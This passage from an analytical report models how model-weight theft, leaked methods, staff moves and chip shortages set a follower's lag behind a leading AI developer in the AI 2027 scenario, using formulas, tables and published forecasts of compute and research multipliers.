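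*Parker Whitfill's Quick Takes*, a short forum post, describes a case in which having the model looks better than having the methods. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A follower that gets hold of GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9, and would take the lead without paying for the research behind the two previous models. The post is about a competitor that OpenAI can't easily stop from using its model, but a stolen copy would serve the same purpose.

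But OpenAI would also have GPT-8, along with the people and systems that produced it, so it is not obvious why the follower would reach GPT-9 first. The trick would be more dangerous if the follower could repeat it with each new model. The follower would then have a continuing flow of models from the leader, and the argument that flows matter more than snapshots would apply to models as much as to methods.

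### Know-how that nobody writes down

One objection to the leakage view is that a leaked document leaves out much of what researchers know. It can describe a training method without explaining which signs warn that a run is about to fail, or which settings only work on certain hardware. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it all down. If enough of AI research is like this, a spy could send home accurate descriptions for years without helping much. This might be another reason DeepCent was six months behind in 2026 despite the leaks.

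But people take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the race to loosen AI rules, points out that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can protect specific information but can't stop employees from using their general skill and experience elsewhere. Unlike a stolen document, a new recruit can also answer questions. Aschenbrenner reported hearing from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had tried to recruit nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper.

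*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had been undergraduates in China. This suggests that China and America draw on a shared pool of talent. It is weaker evidence that know-how is flowing to China, since many of these people may have gone to America and stayed.

Staff moves are also the easiest channel for a worried government to close. In AI 2027, the security crackdown at OpenBrain leaves China relying on one spy by the summer of 2027. A spy can pass on documents and conversations but can't spend six months in Beijing teaching engineers to fix a failing training run. Most of the leaks that remained by then would carry little tacit knowledge.

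A stolen Agent-2 would bring some of that knowledge with it as practical research skill. Its weights wouldn't contain the tricks OpenBrain discovered after the theft, but it could help DeepCent get them working from a bare description. A model that does research and a steady supply of hints are probably worth more together than separately.

### Ideas the follower would have found anyway

A leak matters less when rivals could easily have rediscovered the secret themselves. Some insights are easy to rediscover because the product reveals them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once a company releases one, its rivals know that the approach works and can start trying to reproduce it. A subtle change to the training process may not be visible in the product, so leaking it saves the follower much more time.

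A follower also can't count on finding everything eventually. Aschenbrenner gives an example from the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements showed that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that graphite would absorb too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water instead. If Fermi had published, the Germans could have checked their result against his.

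Aschenbrenner says this wrong turn doomed the German project, but that seems like too much to attribute to one measurement when the project had other problems. I also expect a modern AI company would repeat a cheap experiment that gave a disappointing answer, especially if it knew a rival had succeeded.

Slow rediscovery would also set a follower back further in a takeoff, because the same calendar lag becomes a much larger gap in progress. At OpenBrain's August 2027 multiplier of 25, a follower that took two months to rediscover each method would be more than four years of progress behind. A leak that arrived within a week would avoid most of that delay, if the follower could use it quickly.

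The follower's own AI researchers would also shorten the time to rediscovery, so the same objection can support AI 2027. A stolen Agent-2 would help DeepCent rediscover the methods its spies failed to learn.

### When AIs do the research

Once AIs do most of the research, human spies will have more trouble keeping up with it. A spy reads, remembers and passes on messages at human speed, however fast the research goes. If the number of useful findings grows with the pace of research, one spy will report a smaller and smaller share of them.

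There may also be fewer people to recruit. Dean forecasts that, at the leading American company, the number of employees with access to a substantial part of the latest secrets will fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 in 2027, and to around 100 by the end of that year. Automation makes this possible because fewer people need to know what the company is doing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that an AI workforce may keep secrets better than a human one, in which case leakage would dwindle just when the leader was learning fastest.

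The best reply is that a follower doesn't need most of the findings. Many experiments fail, and many of the successes probably add little. Dean defines security for secrets in terms of losing one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. Ten kilobytes is three or four pages of text. He clearly thinks a tenth of those pages would be worth stealing, though he doesn't claim the pages contain everything of value. Descriptions of the two main advances behind Agent-3 would easily fit in ten kilobytes.

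One well-placed spy could send home descriptions of that length every month. The follower would still need computing power to make the ideas work on its own systems, but its AI researchers could do much of the labour.

The reply fails if automated research advances through thousands of small improvements. The appendix to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report includes famous improvements but also many modest ones, such as better ways to keep training stable or to store numbers in less memory. If automated researchers made a thousand changes like these in a month, and no handful of them accounted for most of the gain, a short message would be of little use. The spy would have to steal the code itself, and steal it again as it changed.

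## The case that computing power decides the gap

A follower needs chips to test a leaked method or run a stolen model. On a third view, leaks and theft are therefore secondary to computing power, because what the follower gains from them depends on how much computing power it owns, and the leader owns more.

AI 2027 contains most of this argument. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. In August 2027 it has 10%, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies combined. By then DeepCent has a stolen model and much leaked research, but it still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". Russia, with no large project of its own, gains little from the secrets it steals.

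When readers objected that the scenario underrated China, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replied that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". This is compatible with Lifland's remark that China is only a few months behind because of the theft. Theft and leakage bring DeepCent close to OpenBrain in models and methods, and chips account for much of the remaining gap. The AI Futures Project thinks methods spread so freely, through papers, poached staff and products, that no country can keep a large lead in them.

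It also explains why America would be only three to six months ahead despite having five times China's computing power. In its account, progress depends on the largest single project, and American companies divide their chips among themselves. It forecasts that a pooled Chinese project would have 10% of the world's computing power, compared with 15 to 20% for the leading American project. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, projects that China's total share will stay at about 13%, while the share of the world's computing power that China uses for advanced AI will rise from 2 or 3% to 12%.

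China can gain from pooling its chips only once. After nearly all of them are pooled, DeepCent's computing power can grow only as fast as the country's total, or about 2.25-fold a year if China's share of the world's computing power stays constant. Dean expects the leading American company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year, and that company has far more room to take over other companies' chips. In AI 2027, a White House contingency plan would use the law to transfer such chips to OpenBrain, raising its share from 20% to 50%.

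### Plenty of researchers, too few experiments

A stolen Agent-2 gives DeepCent research labour, which a takeoff makes abundant. The AI Futures Project describes a case in which AI makes the research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researcher. Progress in that case speeds up only 25-fold, because experiments need chips.

In Dean's forecast for the third quarter of 2027, the leading company, OpenBrain, uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 28% for experiments. With half the chips, DeepCent could run as many AI researchers by giving them 12% of its fleet. Matching the experiments would take another 56%. That would leave DeepCent less than a third of its chips for training models, generating data and everything else, while OpenBrain would have about two-thirds of a fleet twice the size.

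The AI Futures Project understates how much human talent could matter. It supposes that China might have two to four times America's talent, and says this matters little when 1,000 times the talent gives a 25-fold gain. If returns were the same at every scale, two to four times the talent would make research about 40 to 90% faster, which would offset a good part of a twofold chip deficit. The true figure may be lower, since part of the 25-fold gain comes from having better researchers as well as more of them.

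Chips are also unlikely to be the main direct reason for DeepCent's slower pace in August 2027. In Dean's tables, the leading company's computing power grows by only a third between the second and third quarters of that year. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so most of the increase must come from better models. DeepCent's multiplier of 10 is probably due more to the age of its model than to the number of chips it has. Kokotajlo and his coauthors could answer that DeepCent has an old model because it lacked the chips to build a new one.

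The slowdown ending supports the same conclusion. By February 2028 OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, but its multiplier is only a third higher. Comparing multipliers somewhat understates OpenBrain's advantage, because each multiplier measures a project's speed relative to its own speed without AI, and OpenBrain would be faster than DeepCent without AI too.

### Turning a chip deficit into months

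Suppose a follower gets every algorithm as soon as the leader has it, but owns half as many chips. It then stands where the leader stood when the leader's effective compute was half what it is now. Its lag is therefore the time the leader's effective compute takes to double. More generally, if the leader has $r$ times the follower's computing power and its effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the lag in years is

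$$L = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

The figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imply that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a twofold deficit amounts to a lag of about three months ($\ln 2/\ln 15 \approx 0.26$ years).

That rate assumes that algorithms contribute threefold growth a year. A December 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues is about sixfold, with a range from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. The lag is two and a half months at sixfold growth, about five months at onefold, and about six weeks at fiftyfold. The lag is much less uncertain than the estimate of algorithmic progress because it depends only on the logarithm of growth.

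Larger deficits in computing power add less time than one might expect. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, says a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. The formula gives ten months. Counting only the growth in chips would give 17 months, but the gap is shorter because the follower now has better algorithms than the leader used for its earlier models.

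| Leader's advantage in computing power | Example | Lag with the same algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | A Chinese project with 10% of the world's chips, an American one with 15% | 1.8 months |
| 2-fold | DeepCent and OpenBrain in August 2027 | 3.1 months |
| 5-fold | DeepCent and an OpenBrain that has taken its rivals' chips | 7.1 months |
| 10-fold | All of China and all of America, on Alexander's figure | 10.2 months |

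The formula helps explain why DeepCent was six months behind in mid-2026 despite the leaks. By then, DeepCent was using almost half of China's 12% share of the world's computing power, or about 6% of the total. Dean gives the leading American company 14% over roughly the following year, 2.3 times as much, which the formula converts to a lag of nearly four months. DeepCent would have trained its existing models with a smaller share, before most of the pooling, so the shortage of chips could account for the whole six months even if China had all of OpenBrain's methods.

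A shortage of chips causes a much shorter lag in a takeoff. At OpenBrain's August 2027 multiplier of 25, algorithms improve 25 times as fast while chips arrive at the usual rate. Ignoring diminishing returns, effective compute doubles in about nine days, so a follower with the same algorithms and half the chips would be about nine days behind. DeepCent is two months behind, so most of its lag must come from algorithms it doesn't have or hasn't yet put to use.

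Chips may still be the underlying cause of the gap, since having fewer of them slows DeepCent's own search for algorithms. But that matters much less if OpenBrain's discoveries keep leaking to DeepCent. So in a fast takeoff, a twofold chip deficit produces a lag of months only if the leaks slow or stop.

### How much computing power China has

So far, the scenario's estimate of China's share looks about right. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems and finds that America has about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The *Compute Forecast* for a later scenario about Europe compares the AI Futures Project's assumption of 11% for China in 2026 with 11.5% in Epoch AI's data on chip owners. The second figure is a share of electrical power, so it probably overstates China's share of computing power, because Chinese chips tend to be less efficient.

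Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, tried to count the chips available to China. He estimates that they amount to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Just over a million of China's H100-equivalents are in foreign datacentres that Chinese companies use remotely, and without them China's share is about 9%. His colleague Nick Corvino, in ChinaTalk's companion article, estimated how much computing power China's AI workloads need and got nearly the same answer. They hadn't compared numbers beforehand, though Corvino admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

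Smuggling is one of the largest uncertainties. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Zakaria's figure is about 450,000. He raised his median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot involving $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

These national totals don't give the ratio between the leading projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. A Chinese project that pooled everything Zakaria counted would have had over 60% more than OpenAI. In practice, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others run their own clusters, and the AI Futures Project put DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's total. The scenario's twofold American advantage therefore depends both on China pooling its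 chips and on OpenBrain's computing power growing much faster than China's. That growth is plausible because the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

OpenAI also used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. A state project with no customers could do as much research with half the chips, although a Chinese company that sells its models would not have this advantage.

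Export policy could change the ratio quickly. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power America and China would each add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large exports.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

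Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes Claude, also treats computing power as the most important input. It argues that better algorithms multiply the value of chips but can't replace them, partly because discovering algorithms takes experiments that need chips.

In the paper's first scenario, Washington stops most chip smuggling, closes off Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign datacentres and tightens controls on chipmaking equipment. It also curbs distillation by Chinese companies, which use fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second scenario these channels stay open and Washington loosens its chip controls. Chinese companies also keep using American models to help with their own AI research, and they trail by only a few months.

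The paper doesn't mention stolen weights in either scenario. In its second scenario, Chinese companies still get some of the benefit that DeepCent gets from Agent-2, since they can use a stronger American model for research without having its weights. Chips and access to models both change between the scenarios, so we can't tell which matters more by comparing the two.

The predicted lead also seems too large for a chip shortage alone to produce. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If both countries had the same algorithms, that would put America just under 11 months ahead at ordinary rates of progress. To lead by 12 to 24 months, America would need 15 to 225 times as much effective compute, so China would have to be behind on methods too, possibly far behind.

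Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese developers and is asking for tighter chip controls and a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal. It also buys computing power, which is in short supply. IFP, the think tank whose projections Alexander cites, argues that making chips for China uses manufacturing capacity that would otherwise supply American customers.

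The paper's better evidence is that executives at leading Chinese AI companies say computing power is a main constraint. They might say so partly to get more chips, but a competitor who wants them to have fewer chips agrees with them.

### What methods and stolen models are worth in chips

A developer with fewer chips can make up some of the difference by being more efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget.

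DeepSeek probably saved less than it appeared to. Its figure of $5.6 million covers V3's final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The AI Futures Project treats this as closer to the real cost, but those servers can train many models, so the figure isn't comparable with the cost of one run. The project's stronger objections are that DeepSeek had bought many chips just before export controls took effect, and that American models of about the same date probably offered better performance for their price.

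An efficiency gain also narrows the gap only while the leader doesn't have it. DeepSeek published technical reports on both models, so American companies could use its methods on larger fleets of chips. A method leaked from OpenBrain helps even less, because OpenBrain already uses it. The leak can bring DeepCent level with OpenBrain on algorithms, but DeepCent would need methods that OpenBrain lacks to make up for having half the chips.

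A stolen model saves a lot of computing power at once. On Dean's figures, the leading company has 14% of the world's AI computing power while it trains Agent-2 and uses 36% of that for training, which is 5% of the world's total for about a year. DeepCent had about 6% of the world's total in mid-2026, so it would have had to devote more than four-fifths of its computing power to the same training, even if it knew exactly how.

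Stealing the model's weights doesn't reduce the computing power needed to run it or provide the computing power to train a successor. Dean expects training Agent-3 to take half as much computation as Agent-2 did, spread over March to August 2027. If DeepCent started in March with the full design and half as many chips, it would finish around the beginning of 2028. In Dean's schedule, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-4 in December 2027.

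## How fast a stolen model goes stale, and how much leakage would replace it

When DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February 2027, it closes a six-month lag. Over those six months, OpenBrain had been progressing about twice as fast as it would have without AI, so the theft gains DeepCent about a year of progress at the pace of researchers working without AI. By August, OpenBrain makes that much progress every fifteen days. A copy unchanged since February would soon be far out of date, yet AI 2027 has DeepCent only two months behind in both August and October.

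Dean's security supplement gives research multipliers for both companies at four-month intervals. We can use them to estimate how far behind a follower would be if it had only a frozen copy, only leaks, or some of each. The lags and gaps below are this report's own calculations from those multipliers, and Dean and his coauthors didn't publish them. They can be no more accurate than the multipliers, which are guesses.

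### From multipliers to months

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's | 75% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| OpenBrain's progress since the previous date | – | 1.1 years | 4.1 years | 88 years |
| DeepCent's progress since the previous date | – | 0.8 years | 2.2 years | 21 years |

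The top two rows are Dean's. The progress rows come from adding up each multiplier over time, on the assumption that it grows by a constant percentage between one date and the next. If it rises from $a$ to $b$ over $T$ years, progress in that period is

$$P = T\,\frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}$$

For OpenBrain between April and August, that is a third of a year times $20/\ln 5$, or 4.1 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate the same way in their takeoff simulation. The choice of interpolation matters most at the end of the year, when a straight line from 25 to 1,000 would give OpenBrain 171 years of progress instead of 88. The curve agrees fairly well with the monthly figures in AI 2027. It gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 4 in March, the same as in the story, and 11 in June, when the story has 10. In September the curve is somewhat high, with a multiplier of 63 compared with about 50 in the story.

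DeepCent needs time to get the stolen model working, so each run that includes the theft starts with DeepCent in April at the level OpenBrain had reached in February. OpenBrain made 0.67 years of progress in those two months, which is the starting gap.

### A copy that nobody improves

Suppose the follower runs Agent-2 exactly as it was when stolen, gets the threefold speed-up that OpenBrain got from it, and learns nothing more from OpenBrain. It then makes one year of progress every four months. By August it is 3.3 months behind, and by December it is 5.9 months behind. The progress gap grows from 3.8 years to 91 years over the same period.

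Between August and December, the lag grows by less than four months because the follower is still making progress. As OpenBrain accelerates, the lag comes close to growing by a month per month, which is the fastest it can grow unless the follower goes backwards. The progress gap has no such limit, which is why it gets so large.

The August result depends on the starting point. A follower that had drawn level with OpenBrain in April would be 2.3 months behind in August, which rounds to the scenario's two, so the August figure alone doesn't rule out a frozen copy. The October figure does rule it out, because by then the frozen copy is 4.5 months behind, or 3.8 if it started level, and AI 2027 still has DeepCent two months behind.

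Without the theft, a follower that was six months behind in April, kept DeepCent's multiplier of 1.5 from the previous December and received no leaks would be 7.0 months behind in August and 9.1 in December. Stealing even a frozen copy cuts three to four months from both figures. That estimate may be slightly high, because it uses the threefold speed-up that Agent-2 gave a company with twice as many chips.

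### DeepCent's multipliers as published

In the supplement, DeepCent's multiplier rises from 3 to 4 by April, 10 by August and 200 by December. With those figures, the follower is 1.8 months behind in August and 1.6 in December.

Over the same four months, the progress gap grows from 2.6 years to 70 because OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1,000 by December. DeepCent still gets closer in calendar time because in December it is progressing faster than OpenBrain was in October, when OpenBrain's multiplier was about 158.

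A simple rule explains most of this. If the leader's multiplier grows at a steady exponential rate $g$, and the follower always moves at a fraction $\rho$ of the leader's speed, the starting gap soon stops mattering and the lag settles at

$$L = \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{g}$$

If a follower moves at half the leader's speed, its lag therefore ends up equal to the time the leader's multiplier takes to double. OpenBrain's multiplier doubles about every 1.7 months between April and August 2027. AI 2027 describes DeepCent as moving at half OpenBrain's pace in August and being two months behind, which are quite consistent regardless of what DeepCent stole to reach that pace.

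Under this rule, the predicted lag depends on the speed of the takeoff as well as on what the follower can take, so the two-month figure can't be carried over unchanged to a forecast with a different takeoff speed. If the takeoff were half as fast, OpenBrain's multiplier would take 3.4 months to double, and a follower at half OpenBrain's speed would trail by 3.4 months. After August, when the multiplier doubles every 23 days, the same follower would trail by 23 days.

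The lags of 1.8 and 1.6 months may be a little too short. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and Lifland define each company's multiplier as how much its AI systems would speed up a project with OpenBrain's staff and computing power. DeepCent has half the chips, so it would make less progress than its August multiplier of 10 implies. They guess that cutting a frontier researcher's computing power to a tenth would reduce research speed to 40%, a figure they adjusted from informal polls, including one of six safety researchers. On the same curve, halving the computing power reduces speed to about 76%. If DeepCent moves at 76% of its published multipliers, it is 2.3 months behind in August and 1.9 in December, which closely matches the story.

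Sabotage adds a smaller uncertainty. In Dean's forecast, American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by 40% in December. One of his footnotes implies that the published multipliers already include such losses. If they don't, DeepCent's real multiplier in December is 120 and its lag is about two months.

The multipliers fit the race ending less well. AI 2027 has DeepCent three months behind in November, but the supplement's figures give 1.5 months. For a three-month gap, DeepCent would have to be at OpenBrain's August level in November, which means making only 2.6 years of progress in the three months after August, at an average multiplier of about 10. In the supplement, DeepCent's multiplier would already be about 95 by November. DeepCent's AI seems to improve far more slowly in the story once the company has lost its last spy, whereas in the supplement's table it keeps accelerating.

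### Every method, a month late

Now suppose the follower has a perfect source and gets every OpenBrain insight working in its own systems a month after the discovery. By assumption, its lag is always one month. A stolen snapshot could not keep the lag constant, because it contains nothing that OpenBrain discovers after the theft.

The progress gap still grows, from 1.7 years in August to 54 years in December. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from about 400 to 1,000 during December, so even a month's delay means missing more research than people working without AI would do in 50 years.

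This is the most favourable case for leakage, and it is unrealistic. The follower would need enough chips to train on everything it received, and it would have to do in weeks what took DeepCent's engineers about a month with a finished model. Even then, leaks could only hold the calendar lag down to the time the follower needs to put them to use.

### What share of the insights a follower needs

A real follower would get only some of the leader's insights. How many it needs depends on which gap it is trying to hold.

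Let $m_L$ be the leader's multiplier, $m_F$ the follower's own, and $s$ the share of the leader's new progress that leaks. The progress gap stops growing when the follower's own work and the leaks together equal the leader's output, $m_F + s\,m_L = m_L$, so

$$s = 1 - \frac{m_F}{m_L}$$

Under the supplement's multipliers, DeepCent would need 20% of OpenBrain's new insights in April, 60% in August and 80% in December. A follower with a frozen copy that gives a threefold multiplier would need 40%, 88% and 99.7% in the same months. The requirement rises because the leader accelerates faster than the follower, and over the same period a human spy finds it harder to keep up.

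Those percentages are minimums, because the formula counts every leaked insight as new to the follower. In practice, DeepCent would already have found some of them. If a quarter of the leaks duplicated its own work, in August it would need 80% of OpenBrain's insights instead of 60%. If more than 40% were duplicates, even getting all of OpenBrain's insights wouldn't stop the gap from growing.

The formula also assumes that the follower can use a leak immediately. If every insight takes a month to put to work, the leaks DeepCent uses in August come from OpenBrain's July output, when OpenBrain was slower, and DeepCent would need 90% of that output to match OpenBrain's current pace. In December, even all of November's output would be too little, because it would raise DeepCent's multiplier from 200 to only about 600, compared with OpenBrain's 1,000.

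Keeping the calendar lag constant is much easier. To stay two months behind, a follower only has to move as fast as the leader did two months ago, which in a takeoff is much slower than the leader moves now. If the follower's stolen model triples its research speed but never improves, it could stay two months behind by obtaining about 23% of OpenBrain's new insights between April and August, and about 16% between August and December. Leakage of roughly a fifth of OpenBrain's new insights would therefore replace DeepCent's own improvements to Agent-2, provided that DeepCent can use those insights at once and hasn't already found them.

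Even a tenth makes a large difference over time.

| Follower from April 2027 | Lag in August (months) | Lag in December (months) | Progress gap in December (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, no leaks, multiplier stays at 1.5 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 93 |
| Frozen copy at 3, no leaks | 3.3 | 5.9 | 91 |
| No theft, multiplier stays at 1.5, a tenth of insights leak | 5.4 | 2.8 | 83 |
| Frozen copy at 3, a tenth of insights leak | 2.7 | 2.5 | 82 |
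| DeepCent's published multipliers | 1.8 | 1.6 | 70 |
| Every insight leaks, usable after a month | 1.0 | 1.0 | 54 |

In August, a follower with the frozen stolen model and no leaks is about two months ahead of one with leaks and no stolen model. They are level around the end of September, and by December the follower with leaks is three months ahead. It receives only a tenth of what OpenBrain finds, but a tenth of OpenBrain's 88 years of progress is nearly nine years, while the stolen model provided one year.

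That crossover is the best argument for the leakage view in the scenario's own figures, but it relies on a generous definition of a leak. The follower in that row has AI systems that speed up its research by only 50%, yet it is assumed to absorb nearly nine years of someone else's research in four months. Most of that research would concern models more advanced than any the follower had built. Without a strong model, it might understand very little of the research, and a stolen model would help it understand more.

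Dean also uses a tenth in his test of security for secrets, but he measures it in kilobytes of text, not in progress. One kilobyte could contain the idea behind half a month's progress, or it could be a tenth of the text and contain almost none of the value. By his count, OpenBrain has 20 compromised employees with access to important secrets at the end of 2026, three in April 2027, one in August and none by December, when a tenth of the insights would be worth the most.

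### What took DeepCent from 3 to 10

The theft explains why DeepCent's lag suddenly falls in February. It explains the two-month lag in the autumn only if DeepCent's AI systems keep improving after the theft, and the predicted gap depends on that assumption.

One way to check this is to remove the theft's head start and change nothing else. Suppose DeepCent is still six months behind in April but has the multipliers in the supplement from then on. In August it is 2.6 months behind instead of 1.8. In December it is 1.6 months behind with or without the head start, because the year of progress it copied in February is small compared with the 23 years of progress it has made since April.

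DeepCent probably wouldn't have had those multipliers without Agent-2, because a stolen model contains past research and also does research itself. That leaves open how far Agent-2 could have advanced DeepCent's research without help from spies.

In an idealised case where a developer's multiplier depends only on how far its research has got, and DeepCent has everything OpenBrain has, the theft alone would produce the predicted gap. DeepCent would start in April from OpenBrain's position in February and repeat each of OpenBrain's steps two months later. Its AI would find the advances behind Agent-3, Agent-3 would find those behind Agent-4, and the lag would stay at exactly two months without any leaks.

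DeepCent has only half of OpenBrain's chips, though. If that means it retraces OpenBrain's path at 76% of the speed, its lag grows to three months in August and four in December. That lag is shorter than with the frozen copy but longer than in the story. Leaks of a surprisingly small share of OpenBrain's new insights could make up the difference, about 11% between April and August and about 4% between August and December.

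The dates in the story fit this reading. DeepCent is two months behind in August, when it has just lost its last spy. If it continued alone from there at 76% of the leader's speed, it would be about 2.5 months behind in October and 2.7 in November. AI 2027 puts the gap at two months in October and three in November. I doubt anyone planned this match, since the gaps in the scenario look like rounded judgements and the 76% is a guess extended from another guess. But it shows that a fairly small leak is enough to keep the lag steady when it would otherwise drift upwards.

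DeepCent is also following OpenBrain, so once it learns what Agent-3 can do, it can skip many of OpenBrain's failed experiments. If that saved a quarter of the work, it would offset the shortage of chips with no further leaks. This saving is hard to attribute to either the theft or the spies, because DeepCent needs the stolen model to do the work but learned from the spies what Agent-3 could do.

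A stolen model also gives the thief some of the methods used to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list weights among the places where an insight can be found. An engineer with the file could probably work out much of how the model is built. They would learn less about how OpenBrain chose its training data, and nothing about the experiments that failed. The arithmetic treats this as a one-off gain, because the weights reflect only what OpenBrain had put into Agent-2 by February and can't include methods it discovered in March.

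AI 2027's numbers don't establish that the theft caused most of the rise in DeepCent's multiplier, though it may have. The scenario puts the multiplier at 10 in August but doesn't specify how much of the rise came from Agent-2's own research, how much from the leaked design of Agent-3 and how much from the advantage of going second. A version of the scenario in which the government catches the last spy in March would help to separate these causes. If DeepCent's multiplier still reached 10 by August, the rise would be attributable to the theft.

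### Where more research stops helping

The 70-year gap overstates OpenBrain's advantage if later years of research add less than earlier ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by assuming that an AI's research ability improves by a fixed factor each time cumulative research doubles.

They estimate that the field will have accumulated about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI can first do the work of a median researcher at the leading company. In their central case, the total is 15 years when AI matches the best human researcher and about 34 when it becomes what they call a superintelligent AI researcher, far better than any human. Their coding milestone falls at about the same time as the median-researcher milestone, so 10 years is a reasonable figure for OpenBrain in April 2027.

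OpenBrain would then have accumulated about 14 years by August and 102 by December. DeepCent, with its published multipliers, would have accumulated 11.5 and 33. OpenBrain's total is 1.2 times DeepCent's in August and 3.1 times in December, or 0.3 and 1.6 doublings. The gap grows about fivefold in four months when measured in doublings, compared with 27-fold when measured in years. With diminishing returns, the leader's advantage grows more slowly, but still quickly.

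The totals also give a better idea of how capable each follower's AI would be. In December, DeepCent's AI is just short of a superintelligent researcher, a level OpenBrain's passed some time in the autumn. The follower that gets every insight a month late has a total of about 48 years, and its AI is past that level too. The follower with the frozen copy has a total of about 11 years, and its AI hasn't yet matched the best human researcher.

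DeepCent's lag of 1.6 months leaves it 1.6 doublings behind, and how much that matters depends on how much each doubling improves the AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies that a doubling of total research makes the AI's research labour about 16 times as valuable. They report that Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of takeoff speeds, has a more recent estimate that works out at about 2.3 times. OpenBrain's AI labour in December is worth nearly 100 times as much as DeepCent's on Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure, but about four times as much on Davidson's.

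A hard limit would affect the gap between the companies more than gradually diminishing returns would. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is about to reach the limits of what it can achieve with Agent-4's design in September. If those limits lay 20 years of research beyond OpenBrain's April position, and neither company found a way past them, OpenBrain would reach them in early October. DeepCent, with its published multipliers, would reach them about a month and a half later, which would close the gap. The gap would peak at about 14 years and never approach 70.

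The follower with the frozen copy would reach the same limit in early 2034. A ceiling helps a follower that is already accelerating, but one with only the stolen model would take almost seven years to reach it, unless the leader's methods leaked in the meantime.

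## What real followers show about copying, leakage and independent work

A follower that only ran a stolen model would fall behind almost as fast as the leader advanced. With a continuing supply of new methods, it could stay the same few months behind for years. Since 2023, Chinese companies and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have stayed several months behind the American frontier, and the lag has been fairly steady, with no sustained rise.

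Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, gives an idea of how quickly an unimproved copy would have fallen behind. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.0. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 and is free to download. The margins of error overlap, but by then a rival that had stolen GPT-5 on its release day and never improved it would have had nothing better than a model anyone could download, so the theft would have put it about eight months ahead.

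### How far behind they are

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only hacking skills. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro more broadly in the spring. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, adds a hacking estimate from October.

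| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and best closed models, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
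| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 |

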